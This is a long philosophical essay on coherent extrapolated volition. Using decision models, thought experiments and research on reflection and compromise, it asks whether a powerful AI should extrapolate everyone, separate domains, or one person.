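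In the second case the exit hardly affects the decision. If nobody could change either arrangement, the programmers should choose whichever was more likely to be right, so the threshold would be 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the collective had one chance in ten of leaving regardless of which arrangement was right, because an exit that people use at random doesn't help. A q of 0.2 with an r of 0.9 is only slightly better than random.

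An exit can make a collective worse. Compared with a collective that could never change, one with an exit gains pq from leaving when it should and loses (1 − p)(1 − r) from leaving when it should not. If p is 0.3 and r is 0.9, the exit is worth 0.20 when q is 0.9 but −0.01 when q is 0.2. Fisher's option value cannot be negative because his decision maker never misuses new information.

How reliable the exit has to be depends on how confident someone is in the individual arrangement. With r at 0.9 and s at 0, someone who is 70% confident in it should start with the collective only if q is above about 0.61. Someone who is 30% confident should start with the collective whatever q is. Whether majorities would let people go therefore matters to the first person's choice but not the second's, even if they disagree only about p.

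The third case depends on how easily separate individuals can merge. If the programmers made this easier with an amendment clause, people might also merge when they should not. Suppose each starting arrangement has a 90% chance of being kept if it is right and a 50% chance of being changed if it is wrong. The threshold is then 0.5 again, so the programmers should choose the arrangement they think is more likely to be right.

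### Unequal stakes and early harm

The two possible mistakes may not be equally bad. Let k be how many times worse it is to miss the individual arrangement when it is right than to miss the collective one when it is right. The threshold becomes

p < (r − s) / ((r − s) + k(1 − q))

When k is 3, r is 0.9 and s is 0, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.75 if q is 0.9, and from 0.53 to 0.27 if q is 0.2. If missing the collective arrangement is instead three times worse than the opposite mistake, and q is 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.53 to about 0.77. A libertarian would choose a high k, while someone who worried mainly about owners torturing the minds they create would choose a low one.

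The collective may also harm people before it releases them. Suppose this harm destroys a fraction h of the value of reaching the individual arrangement, so that q(1 − h) replaces q in the original formula. If h is 0.3, the threshold falls from 0.90 to about 0.71 when q is 0.9, but only from 0.53 to 0.51 when q is 0.2. Early harm matters less when the collective seldom releases people, because most of the loss then comes from people who never get out.

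Yudkowsky expected little early harm because he wanted the dynamic to search for future regrets before acting. He wrote that if people would predictably scream later, "the rules change now". That would keep h near zero only if the dynamic predicted well.

The OECD cites climate policy as a case where waiting is partly irreversible. A government that postpones cutting emissions avoids spending money it could not recover, but warming continues, and some of the damage may be permanent. A collective start has the same problem if people have to live under it while they decide.

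Some libertarians believe that coercion is forbidden whatever the odds. They would reject the idea of giving h a value, and the model can't be used to persuade them, since no value of p would justify a collective start. A libertarian who only thought that freedom was worthless to someone who had once been coerced could set h at 1, which gives a threshold of 0.47 when r is 0.9 and s is 0.

### Who holds the option

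A similar argument appears in debates about human extinction. Some people are unsure whether humanity's future will be good, particularly if people settle other planets and spread suffering there. They may still want to prevent extinction because it can't be undone, while if humanity survives, our descendants could learn more and decide to stay on Earth.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, accept this argument but think it has limited force. To decide against settling space, our descendants would have to understand the question better than we do, care enough about others to give up what they could gain, and stop anyone from going anyway. People like that would probably settle space fairly decently if they went. The worst futures are more likely to come from indifferent or malicious rulers, who would not use the option.

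They illustrate this with invented numbers. We do not know whether avoiding suffering matters far more than creating happiness, or whether the people who control the future will be good or indifferent.

| Value of settling space | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding suffering matters far more | −100 | −10 |
| Happiness matters as well | −5 | 100 |

The option to stay on Earth changes only the −10, which becomes 0 because good people would not go. If all four cases are equally likely, this raises the expected value by 2.5. The −100 still lowers it by 25. In a separate calculation, Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the option's value at 0.07 on a scale where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9.

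An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, collects several versions of this objection. In one, Lukas Gloor writes that if careful, altruistic people end up in control, "most bad futures will already have been averted".

The objection applies to q in the model. A collective might need to release people because they would be happier apart, or because a majority was mistreating a minority. In the second case, the stakes are higher and the majority is less likely to let people go.

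Suppose the individual arrangement is right with probability 0.4, split equally between a mild case and a hostile case. In the mild case, the collective leaves nine times in ten, and the loss from missing the right arrangement is 1. In the hostile case, it leaves one time in ten, and the loss is 4. With r at 0.9 and s at 0, the possibility that the collective arrangement is right adds 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to the expected gain from a collective start.

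If we use the average q of 0.5 and the average cost of 2.5, the expected loss from a collective start is 0.4 × 0.5 × 2.5 = 0.5, so the collective start is slightly better. Calculating the two cases separately gives a loss of (0.2 × 0.1 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.9 × 4) = 0.74, so the individual start is clearly better. A high average q can therefore be misleading if the exit fails mainly where people need it most.

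But extinction would leave nobody, whereas an individual start gives domains to the same people, including any bad majority. If most people were cruel, they would own most of the domains, and they would refuse to merge if that meant they had to stop torturing the minds they had created. So s, like q, would be lowest in the cases where it mattered most.

Leaving the option to people's extrapolated volitions might also work better than leaving it to ordinary descendants. Extrapolation supplies the extra knowledge that Brauner and Grosse-Holz require and, if Yudkowsky is right, some of the extra kindness. People also would not need to coordinate, because the dynamic would carry out the decision. A badly built extrapolation would lose these advantages.

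One commenter on the forum essay thought the argument was strongest for a person who can still make their own choices later. The commenter did not trust humanity to make the same choices and often expected it to make the opposite ones. A member of a collective who lacks the votes to leave is in a similar position.

### Exits that close

The chance of leaving may also shrink with time. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) describes "lock-in escape velocity", where a short period of entrenched power can turn into a longer one. His example is leaders who form a single world government and entrench themselves.

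Suppose a collective that ought to release its members has a 5% chance of doing so each year. If that chance stays constant, the collective is more than 99% likely to release them within a century. If the chance halves every year as the majority becomes more secure, the collective is slightly less than 10% likely to ever release them. The two cases would look the same in the first year, but q would be close to 1 in the first case and about 0.1 in the second.

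MacAskill's example is about human leaders, but *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, from the research organisation Forethought, lists other ways the future could become hard to change: institutions enforced by AI, global concentration of power, the settlement of space, the first immortal beings, the design of new kinds of beings, and people's ability to make lasting changes to themselves. The last of these could close the way out without anyone losing a vote, because members who had altered themselves to like the collective would no longer want to leave it.

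*Persistent Path-Dependence*, the paper behind that summary, roughly estimates how much might become fixed. It puts the expected fall this century in the variance of the future's value (how widely possible futures differ in value) at about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control from people. The estimate is a personal judgement about the world in general, not about collective volition.

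An individual dynamic with fixed rules would be an institution enforced by AI from its first day. A collective start would only risk becoming just as fixed. Its members could reduce that risk by deciding early whether to separate, but they would then have less time to learn whether they wanted to.

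## If I would choose the collective on reflection, why not extrapolate only me?

The programmers could also give one person's volition all the power, including the power to bring in everyone else. Someone who knew more and had thought longer would include everybody if that were a good idea, and would be glad not to have started that way if it were a bad one. Readers of Yudkowsky's proposal have often made this argument in comments on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. It is harder to answer than the case for separate domains because, like his proposal, it relies on extrapolation to correct the programmers' mistakes.

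### The argument from one's own standards

Suppose Ruth builds the machine and has it extrapolate only her. Let u(x) measure how good an outcome x is by the standards she would hold on reflection. Her volition picks the outcome with the highest score, and one of the things it can pick is a switch to a collective dynamic, C. Therefore

max u(x) ≥ u(C)

because the best of several options cannot be worse than one of them.

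For example, Ruth might score the full dam at 6 and the smaller pond, which the three heirs would choose together, at 5. If she values deciding together at 2, the collective decision is worth 7 to her, so on reflection she would bring in Omar and Lena. If she values it at only 0.5, the collective decision is worth 5.5, so she would build the dam. Either way, she does at least as well by her own standards as if she had started with all three.

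This works even if Ruth isn't selfish, because her scores already reflect any concern she has for Omar and Lena. In the discussion of *Moral Alignment*, an essay about AI that would serve all sentient life, one commenter asks whether another is judging that goal by their own values. If so, the first commenter argues, a machine aligned to that person alone would be "at least as good".

Yudkowsky's own account of morality strengthens the argument. According to Arbital, when someone asks what is right, they are asking what they would want if they had complete information, had weighed every argument, and fully understood and controlled their own minds. A machine that extrapolated Ruth correctly would therefore do what Ruth means by "right". Adding Omar and Lena could not make the result more right in her sense, and might make it less right.

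But Yudkowsky did not claim that the collective would produce the best result by his own standards. In 2004 a reader asked whether he believed everyone else wanted what he wanted. Yudkowsky said no. He had his own moral philosophy, under which the conclusions of humankind's volition might or might not matter, and he described extrapolating everyone as "just my attempt not to be a jerk". So he could accept the inequality and still refuse to extrapolate only himself.

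### A hatch that opens towards the collective

If Ruth starts with only her own volition, she can later give power to all three heirs. If she starts with all three and then decides she should have kept control, Omar and Lena would have to vote to give it back. They might, as Omar did when he voted to let Ruth choose the farm plan, but we could hardly expect eight billion people to do the same.

| Starting point | Can it become a collective? | Can it become separate domains? | Can it put Ruth in sole charge? |
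|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's volition | It already is one | If enough volitions agree | If enough volitions agree, which is very unlikely |
| Separate domains under fixed rules | No | It already has them | No |
| Ruth's volition | If her volition chooses it | If her volition chooses it | It already does |

Yudkowsky advised against starting with a step that people cannot take back. For Ruth, starting with everyone cannot be undone but starting alone can, so following his advice now seems to mean starting alone.

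This reverses Yudkowsky's 2004 asymmetry without refuting it, because he was comparing the collective with separate domains, whose rules no volition can change. In a single-person dynamic, Ruth's volition governs every rule. A collective and a single person can therefore both correct the programmers' mistakes, so the one-way hatch argument gives no reason to prefer either.

The reversed hatch is also available only to Ruth. Lena cannot undo Ruth's sole power, and the result may be terrible by Lena's standards. Lena could use the same inequality to show that the machine should extrapolate only her, and anyone else alive could do the same for themselves. Starting with one person therefore protects only that person from what Yudkowsky called Singularity Regret.

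### What the inequality takes for granted

The inequality holds for Ruth's actual reflective standards. A dynamic that extrapolated her badly would choose what was best by other standards, and she might have no way to recover. Whether other people's volitions would help catch such an error is a separate question.

It also assumes that one option is best. Arbital describes a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, so whichever topping they get, they would prefer another. Helpers could offer all three toppings at once and see which one the person picks, measure which gives the most enjoyment, or explain the circle and ask again. They could also let the person choose freely and only make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. These methods may give different answers, so somebody has to choose a method before the person has a single set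 of standards.

A single person's motives can conflict in other ways. Arbital adds greater self-control to its account of extrapolation, but notes that this raises the question of which parts of the self should control which others. A rule for settling conflicts among Ruth's motives serves much the same purpose as a rule for settling conflicts among the three heirs. Extrapolating only one person reduces this problem but does not remove it. Ruth's motives might also coexist while she manages a farm but conflict once the whole future depends on which one prevails.

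Power could change Ruth too. If the dynamic keeps extrapolating her as she lives on, it will eventually start from someone who has spent years with nobody able to refuse her. Suppose the first extrapolation produces a plan to include everyone after thirty years of preparation, and each year there is a 2% chance that a new extrapolation no longer includes the plan. The chance that the plan survives is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. Extrapolating her only once, from her mind before she had any power, avoids this drift, but the dynamic then ignores anything she later learns about herself.

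The inequality can fail even if Ruth's volition is accurate and stable, because starting with one person rules out some options. Her volition can bring in Omar and Lena later, but it cannot give them a say from the beginning. Suppose Ruth thinks it is half a point worse for them to receive a say as her gift than to have had one all along. Bringing them in is then worth 6.5 to her, while starting with them would have been worth 7, so by her own standards she would have done better to start with the collective.

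For the same reason, she can't find out whether she ought to take sole power by first taking it. She could build a machine that only reported her extrapolated volition, like the reporting machines Goertzel proposed, and read its answer before giving anyone control. That would keep most of the argument's appeal, since she would still be consulting her own better judgement, but it would not show that her volition should run the world.

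### Two replies that exclude nearly everyone

Yudkowsky faced the argument again when he explained why the extrapolation base should not include all mammals. Arbital gives three replies.

1. The programmers could be wrong that mammals matter morally. If people would decide on reflection that mammals do matter, their extrapolated volitions will protect them anyway, and if not, building mammals in from the start would make the error hard to remove.
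2. Caring about animals' welfare does not require giving their volitions a share of power. Extrapolated animals might want very strange things, such as to become emperors ruling over other, suffering animals.
3. People disagree about animals. To avoid a fight over who rules the world, those who want to protect animals should spend some of their own share of influence on it.

He concedes that the first two replies would work equally well for contributors to the project who wanted to extrapolate only themselves. They could be wrong to include everybody else, their own volitions could include the others later if that was right, and other people's volitions might contain "some spectacular horror". The contributors could also care about other people without giving them a vote.

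Only the third reply gives a reason to treat other people differently from animals. Mammals are not paying for the project, allowing it to go ahead, or likely to get angry at programmers who seem to be taking over the world. Yudkowsky gives a similar answer about the dead. The physicist Leo Szilard cannot complain about being left out, and he can be extrapolated later if enough people would, on reflection, think it fair.

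If the programmers only wanted to avoid a fight, they could also leave out young children and uncontacted tribes, who cannot oppose the project. Arbital includes them partly because they will live in the future that the machine shapes, and partly because ignoring powerless living people seems much more like being a jerk than ignoring powerless dead ones. Both reasons seem to apply to chimpanzees as well. Arbital's other reasons are that relatives might take offence and that "everyone alive" is a simple boundary. These do favour children over chimpanzees, but they are again about keeping the peace. Fairness to the powerless therefore supports including more beings than Yudkowsky does, while avoiding a fight might support including fewer.

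### Dennis and the terrorists

In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky imagines a man, Dennis, who thinks fairness requires that he own the world and objects that extrapolating everyone is unfair to him. Yudkowsky asks what other people would want a programmer to do about Dennis, rather than trying to change Dennis's mind. He says he will delete the speaker's own name from any advice before reading it. Nobody can then recommend themselves, so even an entirely selfish person would tell him to ignore people like Dennis.

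Deleting names rules out the advice "extrapolate Ruth" but not "let whoever builds the machine extrapolate themselves". Lena is unlikely to recommend that, since she is not building a machine. But if Dennis were the builder, he would not need her advice, and he would still have the argument from his own standards.

In another of Yudkowsky's thought experiments, al-Qaeda programmers have the skill to build the machine and enough caution to fear ruining the future of Islam by mistake. One of them asks what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building the same kind of machine. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he would refuse. They need advice that he would accept and that would help even someone who was badly wrong. They decide to follow that advice themselves, in case they are badly wrong too.

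Yudkowsky, who fits the description, applies the same test to himself. He thinks the terrorists would tell him to extrapolate an Eliezer who knew more and had thought longer, rather than trust his present self. They would still fear that this Eliezer carried his old mistakes, so they would also tell him to include the whole world, knowing he would never agree to include only Muslims. Advice to extrapolate only himself would fail the test, because the terrorists would not give it.

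*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a LessWrong essay, rejects this reasoning. It compares the thought experiment to a veil of ignorance, in which people choose rules without knowing who they will be, and objects that nobody is actually behind one. Its author would want al-Qaeda's programmers to extrapolate all of humanity, because humanity is a better choice than any group they would pick. He sees no inconsistency in picking a group he considers better still, and suggests winners of the Nobel science prizes. He would not choose a single person, because that person might turn out to be a psychopath.

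The objection is partly reasonable, because Ruth knows that she is not a terrorist and it would be odd for her to act as though she didn't. But the terrorists in the story are just as confident that they are good people, so her confidence alone should not persuade her. She needs evidence of her good judgement that they could not also claim.

Yudkowsky had already answered a similar proposal from a reader, Samantha Atkins, who suggested that the best volition might belong to a rare individual or group. He replied that if even our best people might not be good enough, the machine would have to extrapolate them further, and asked why it should not then extrapolate everyone. Someone who favours starting with one person can reply that if extrapolation can make anybody good enough, extrapolating Ruth would be sufficient. If people would still want very different things after extrapolation, the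 choice of whom to extrapolate matters a great deal, and Ruth has a strong reason to prefer herself.

### Agreeing before anyone knows the answer

The other two reasons for including everyone concern what people can agree on. A focal point, or Schelling point, is a choice that people would expect one another to make without communicating. Two friends who lose each other in a city might both go to the main railway station. Yudkowsky thinks that "extrapolate everyone alive" is a focal point.

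Arbital compares it to a disagreement between two scientists about the mass of the electron. One believes the mass is a million times greater than the other does. Neither wants an AI programmed with the other's number or with a number in between. But they could agree to give the AI good rules of evidence and let it work out the answer, since each expects to be right. Agreeing will be easier before the AI has announced a result.

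Alice and Bob may expect their volitions to differ. If Alice wants Carol to support extrapolating only Alice, she must persuade Carol that Alice's volition is closer to Carol's than Bob's is. Yudkowsky asks why they would not just agree to extrapolate everybody. They can make that agreement now and set up checks to ensure that whoever later builds the machine keeps to it.

An obvious choice is not necessarily a good one. Commenters on *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* discussed which single person people would pick if they had to match one another's choice, and suggested the Pope or the Dalai Lama. Two of them agreed that the Pope would be the most likely choice but a bad one to extrapolate, although another thought the resulting world might be fairly pleasant.

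Agreement matters to Ruth because it could raise her chance of success, whereas the inequality assumes that she would be as likely to succeed alone as with everyone's support. Suppose she values a future under her own volition at 10, one under everyone's at 7, and failure at 0. She should then work alone only if her chance of success alone is at least 70% of her chance with everyone's support.

Rivals make the problem worse. In a comment on *a problem shared by many different alignment targets*, an essay critical of machines that would do what a group wants, one reader expects AI developers to prefer their own goals to everyone's. Suppose two projects are equally likely to finish first, and each also values a future under its rival's volition at 0. The table gives the expected value to one project.

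| | Rival extrapolates everyone | Rival extrapolates itself |
|---|---|---|
| This project extrapolates everyone | 7 | 3.5 |
| This project extrapolates itself | 8.5 | 5 |

Each project does better by extrapolating only itself, whatever its rival does. But if both do so, each expects 5, whereas each would get 7 if both chose the collective. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Yudkowsky wrote that "a determined altruist can always find a way to cooperate" in one. To cooperate, the projects need a way to check on each other, or enough similarity that each can count on the other to reason as it does. If both valued the collective at only 4, they would prefer to compete, although the table leaves out the damage that a race might do.

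These numbers are invented, and Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know whether careful projects would have anything to fight over. But the example shows that the argument about cooperation applies only if Ruth has a rival or someone could interfere with her. Otherwise, she would be choosing between 10 and 7, and only fairness would give her a reason to choose 7.

### How much weight each person should get

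People who agree to extrapolate everyone still have to decide how much each volition counts. Yudkowsky gives every living person equal weight. In a comment on the Arbital page, a reader doubts that this is an obvious point of agreement and imagines five people who each want a different rule. One wants equal weight for everyone alive. Another would add every creature that a machine could plausibly extrapolate. A rich woman wants to weight people by their present influence, a traditionalist wants to include everyone who has ever lived, and a mother of many children wants to include future generations.

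The commenter also argues that equal weights are a strange way to prevent conflict. Someone trying to prevent it would give each person enough influence to have no reason to fight, but equal weights would take nearly all influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation matters most.

Suppose a group of 1,000 people has a 10% chance of winning a fight for control, and the fight would destroy half of the total. Fighting is then worth 5% of the total to them, so they would accept any larger share instead, provided they value influence in proportion to its size. With eight billion people, equal weights would give them only about one eight-millionth. If every group's chance of winning were known, the shares needed to keep the peace would add up to no more than half of the total, so at least half could be divided equally among everyone.

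The group might settle for much less if its members mainly wanted comfortable lives, since a powerful machine could probably provide those for everyone. The commenter accepts this but points out that many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world. People with those wishes compete for resources however rich everyone becomes.

Someone who favours equal weights can answer that any formula based on power gives people more to argue about, because they would have to estimate each group's chance of winning, and every group would have reason to exaggerate its own. "One living person, one share" needs no such estimate. But the negotiators would probably be few and powerful, and they might find it easier to agree on a rule that favoured them.

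A reply to the comment mentions two sections added to the page, but expresses doubt that they will satisfy the commenter. One of them does give contributors some extra influence. The machine first extrapolates everyone with equal weight. It then extrapolates only the contributors, weighted by how much they contributed, and their volition can accept or reject the first result but not change it. If they reject it, the machine extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of people's volitions that would act alone and without concern for others if it had unchecked power. If the contributors' volition rejects this second result too, the machine shuts down.

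Dennis could hardly complain about the second round, because if people may act without regard for others, the others may exclude him without regard for his wishes. Ruth's volition would probably stay in, since she cares about the other heirs even though she would have preferred to decide alone. But for investors or researchers who want a particular future, a power to reject bad outcomes is worth much less than a larger share in choosing the outcome.

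## Would everyone choose the collective after enough reflection?

Disputes about whom to extrapolate would matter much less if everyone, given enough knowledge and thought, would choose the collective anyway. Reflection could lead people to that choice in more than one way. Ruth, Omar and Lena, the heirs deciding whether to dam their stream, might do any of the following:

1. Come to share the same values. All three would want the smaller pond that spares the orchard, and it would not matter whose volition decided.
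2. Keep different values but agree on a fair procedure. Ruth would still prefer the full dam, but she would think it wrong to build it without the other two.
3. Accept a common procedure as a bargain. Ruth would build the full dam if she could, but Omar and Lena can stop her, so she settles for deciding together.

People who expect everyone to agree after reflection often do not say whether the agreement would come from shared values, a sense of fairness, or a bargain. If Omar and Lena lost the power to stop Ruth, shared values or a sense of fairness would still restrain her, but a bargain would not.

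### Would rational people want the same things?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that people have reasons to act only if all fully rational people would converge in what they want, and that we can have some confidence that they would. He defined a fully rational person as someone who has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and reasons correctly. Such a person is also free of depression and apathy, and has desires that fit together. This is close to what Yudkowsky supposes in extrapolation, so if Smith was right, we might expect extrapolated volitions to agree.

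Tastes seem to be an exception, since no amount of thought will make everyone prefer beer to wine. Smith answered that a taste is part of a person's circumstances, so a beer drinker and a wine drinker can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to visit a good wine bar.

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, replies that this works only for preferences that people regard as tastes. Someone who dislikes spinach is usually willing to eat it if they come to like it, but someone who opposes cruelty wants never to be cruel, even if they come to enjoy it. Allan Gibbard, who drew this distinction, calls the second kind of preference an ideal. For Smith to be right, all rational people would have to agree about which preferences are tastes and hold the same ideals. But some ideals are purely personal. If someone wants to dress fashionably even if they stop caring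 how they look, and doesn't think anyone else must do the same, it is hard to see what mistake more knowledge would correct.

Sobel also denies that reasons depend on agreement. Suppose a woman reflects perfectly and then discovers that other rational people ended up wanting different things. Smith would have to tell her that she has no reason to do anything. Sobel thinks it is coherent to say that her projects give reasons to her and not to others.

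Even if Smith were right that rational people's desires would converge, the collective might not get the agreement it needs. He meant that rational people would want the same kinds of things for themselves. Their desires would converge in this sense if each person wanted only their own pleasure. Ruth's and Omar's desires would also converge if each wanted the barn, but they would still quarrel over it. Yudkowsky's coherence requires agreement about what should happen, including who gets the barn.

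Smith has since abandoned the argument. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) explains that he had required convergence to avoid relativism, on which what is desirable differs from person to person, without positing non-natural moral facts. He now thinks this route "leads to a dead end". He still believes morality is objective, and tries to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent, a being that can learn about the world and satisfy its desires in it. If this succeeds, all reflective agents share certain duties, but they could still want very different futures.

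### Different starting points and different paths

The philosopher Sharon Street holds that people's reasons depend on the values they start with. She describes "ideally coherent eccentrics", whose values seem absurd or monstrous to the rest of us but who have made no mistake by their own standards. Joe Carlsmith gives similar examples in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), including people who maximise suffering, eat bricks, or do not care what happens to them on future Tuesdays. Better information would only help them act on these values more effectively.

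Most real people start much closer together than that. But Carlsmith thinks that even one person might reach different values by different paths. For instance, an altruist might learn that reading a novel with no falsehoods or errors of logic would turn them into an egoist. They might call this change brainwashing before reading the novel, but would call it insight afterwards. Yudkowsky's formula allows only changes that the person would endorse, but this does not settle the matter, because the altruist would give different answers before and after reading. Imagining that the altruist had read every book would not settle it either, if the result depends on which one they read first.

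The programmers could let people choose how they want to be extrapolated, but Carlsmith points out that people may be torn about this too. Telling them to use the best method would be like telling a group divided over voting rules to vote by the best rule. He allows that many methods might give roughly the same result. Even if they didn't, the results might still share some patterns, since very few of anyone's possible future selves would want to fill the universe with helium.

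Goertzel supposed that one person would reach different outcomes in different surroundings. Nobody knows whether this is true, but if it is, even the most common outcome depends on how we count. Suppose Ruth would reach outcome A in 90% of plausible surroundings and outcome B in the rest, while Omar and Lena would each reach A in 40% and B in 60%. Averaged over all three, A is more common, at about 57%, even though two of the three heirs are more likely to reach B.

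People who agree about a great deal today may agree only because they have not reflected for long. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, compares them to walkers who leave the same spot in different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Much present agreement also concerns things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only getting what one wants will both favour curing diseases. With far greater power, the first might create constant bliss in which nobody wants much, and the second might see little value in it.

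Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters could want different futures. To want the same future, they would also have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Suppose reflection leaves ten such questions open, and the two have a 90% chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others. Their chance of agreeing on all ten is only about 35%.

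A collective can work with much less agreement. Forethought asks whether people would agree closely enough to bring about nearly the best possible future, whereas Yudkowsky's dynamic acts where volitions agree and leaves other matters open. In the example, the two people still agree on any one question nine times out of ten. They might therefore agree on enough to prevent disasters and choose a successor to the initial dynamic, even if they never agreed on what an ideal world would be.

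If there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes, people might discover them through reflection and come to agree. Forethought doubts that everyone would act on them. The truth might seem alien, and people who suspected it would require them to give up what they loved might choose not to learn it. Extrapolation avoids this last problem by assuming that people have the knowledge, whether or not they would have sought it. But Carlsmith asks whether we should impose full information on someone who would rather remain deceived. If extrapolation respects that wish, more of people's original differences will remain.

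### Bensinger's prediction

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, predicted in an online discussion that extrapolating his brain alone would give the same ultimate answers as extrapolating everyone's. He thought his volition would probably prefer a process that took everyone into account, and could switch to it. He also expected that the universe contains so much that his selfish desires would be satisfied almost immediately, leaving the rest for the welfare of other minds.

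The first reason combines the argument from one's own standards with a guess about Bensinger's standards. It supports his prediction only if his volition would be to give up control completely. If it were instead to consult everyone but overrule them about, say, animal suffering, the answers would differ.

Even if every heir would choose a collective after enough reflection, the heirs might disagree about who belongs in it. The result could then depend on whose volition the machine extrapolated first.

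The second reason applies to desires that are easy to satisfy, such as the desire for a comfortable home, but Forethought gives examples of selfish desires that are hard to satisfy. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, want to collect galaxies, or want more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. Wealth has not made people reliably generous so far. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, so with a 5% return they could give away $800 billion a year without spending their capital. They give about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that $800 billion.

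As people become richer, they satisfy the easy desires first, so what they do with the rest of their wealth depends on desires that can never be fully satisfied. For Bensinger, this seems to be a concern for other minds. But suppose Nadia wants almost nothing for herself and believes that as much of the universe as possible should consist of temples to her god. If the machine extrapolated only her, it might build temples everywhere. If it extrapolated everyone and they divided the universe equally, she would get about one eight-billionth of it for temples. Abundance does not make the collective more attractive to her, because she has hardly any selfish desires to satisfy.

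More knowledge might change Nadia's mind, for example if her god does not exist. But if building the temples is an ideal in Gibbard's sense, she also wants to remain someone who would build them. A version of her that was more the person she wishes she were could then be more devoted.

Viktor is a harder case. He believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer forever. Punishing them would take few resources in a rich universe, so abundance only makes it easier to arrange. He also wouldn't be content with a share of his own, because his wish is about what happens to other people. He might sincerely favour giving everyone an equal say on every question except punishment. Extrapolating him alone could then give the same answers as extrapolating everyone on nearly every subject, but a terrible answer on punishment. If everyone were included, the strong objections of his victims and many others would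 probably prevent the punishment.

Neither case refutes Bensinger, who was predicting only his own volition and may well be right about it. But his prediction would also have to be true of Nadia and Viktor to show that it does not matter whom the machine extrapolates.

### Would people agree on what is fair?

People already live together under common rules without sharing values. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, think this is how societies work. They reject the idea, in connection with which they cite Yudkowsky's 2004 essay, that a society has a deep aim everyone's better self would endorse, so all disagreement comes from misunderstanding. In their view, no argument will remove people's differences, and societies hold together because they have ways of resolving conflicts. Their criticism is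 a little unfair to Yudkowsky, who accepted that humankind might not want anything coherent, but their account suggests that people can share procedures without sharing values.

It gives less reason to think that people would endorse those procedures on reflection. Leibo and colleagues hold that people follow conventions because of precedent and norms because of others' approval or disapproval. Many of these rules are arbitrary. People may still endorse an arbitrary rule when they need some rule, such as which side of the road to drive on. But someone who obeys a rule only from fear of disapproval might drop it after thinking about it, so extrapolation could remove some of today's agreement.

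People might nevertheless have similar ideas of a fair compromise. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared two ways of choosing among options that affect three groups of equal size. One adds the groups' gains and picks the largest total. The other, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies them:

sum = u₁ + u₂ + u₃

Nash product = u₁ × u₂ × u₃

Here u₁ is the first group's gain, and so on. Two options in their example would reduce the average cost of a medical visit:

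| Saving for each group | Sum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|
| $1, $101, $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| $51, $51, $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours the first option, although one group gains almost nothing. The Nash product favours the second.

Adults in the United States chose the "best compromise" from three options in a series of such cases. The experiment had four versions, with different charts or none, and each produced 216 answers to cases where the formulas disagreed. Without charts, 54% of answers matched the Nash product and 17% matched the sum, while guessing would give about 33% for each. With charts, between 67% and 76% matched the Nash product, and the highest figure came from people who saw a chart designed to display the sum.

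The results without charts are less reliable than they look. When both formulas favoured the same option, participants chose it in only 42% of answers, so many may not have followed the numbers. With charts, they chose it in 64% to 76% of answers.

If extrapolated people shared this preference, they might choose a collective that protects small groups better than simple addition does. The two formulas might still often lead to the same decision. Moore and colleagues generated 19,657 cases with gains of 1, 51 or 101, and the formulas gave different results in only 162 (0.8%). When gains could take any value from 1 to 101, the results differed in about 17% of cases.

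But it is easier to be fair to other people than to give something up. The participants were judging between groups, and the experiment did not assign them to one that would lose $50 under the equal option. Moore and colleagues also gave every group the same fallback, which is what it would get without an agreement, and the Nash product depends on that fallback. Someone who could build the machine alone would have a much better fallback than everyone else. They might accept the formula and still disagree with the others about the baseline for measuring each person's gains.

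### What deliberation changes

Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin introduced, give people a chance to reflect before they answer. The organisers poll a representative sample, provide information, let people discuss the question in small groups, and poll them again. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) observe in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that the second poll shows what the public would think if it were better informed. The result is something like a modest, real version of a collective volition.

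In 2013 Christian List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean used these polls to study how deliberation affects the structure of opinion. They found that it moved people's preferences closer to being single-peaked, though people did not generally agree more about what to do. Preferences are single-peaked when the options form a line and each person likes them less the further they are from that person's favourite. Suppose the heirs are choosing between no dam, a low dam and a high one. Ruth's order of high, low, none is single-peaked, and so is Lena's order of none, low, high. An order of high, none, low is not, because the low dam lies between the other two but is ranked last.

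If all three heirs have single-peaked preferences on the same line, majority votes cannot form a cycle, and the middle heir's favourite beats every other option. Deliberation had more effect on less prominent issues and on people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively.

These findings suggest that reflection could help a common procedure work even if people's values remained far apart, because a vote would more often produce a clear winner. But Lena can understand that the low dam is the middle option and still think the majority has no right to build it.

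In another experiment, published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues used an AI system to help people with different political opinions reach closer agreement. Participants wrote down their views, and the system drafted statements for the group and chose among them by predicting how each member would rate them. The members then criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it. They tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators, and their views were closer together afterwards. However, people may endorse the same statement for different reasons, and wording that everyone accepts may avoid the points they disagree on.

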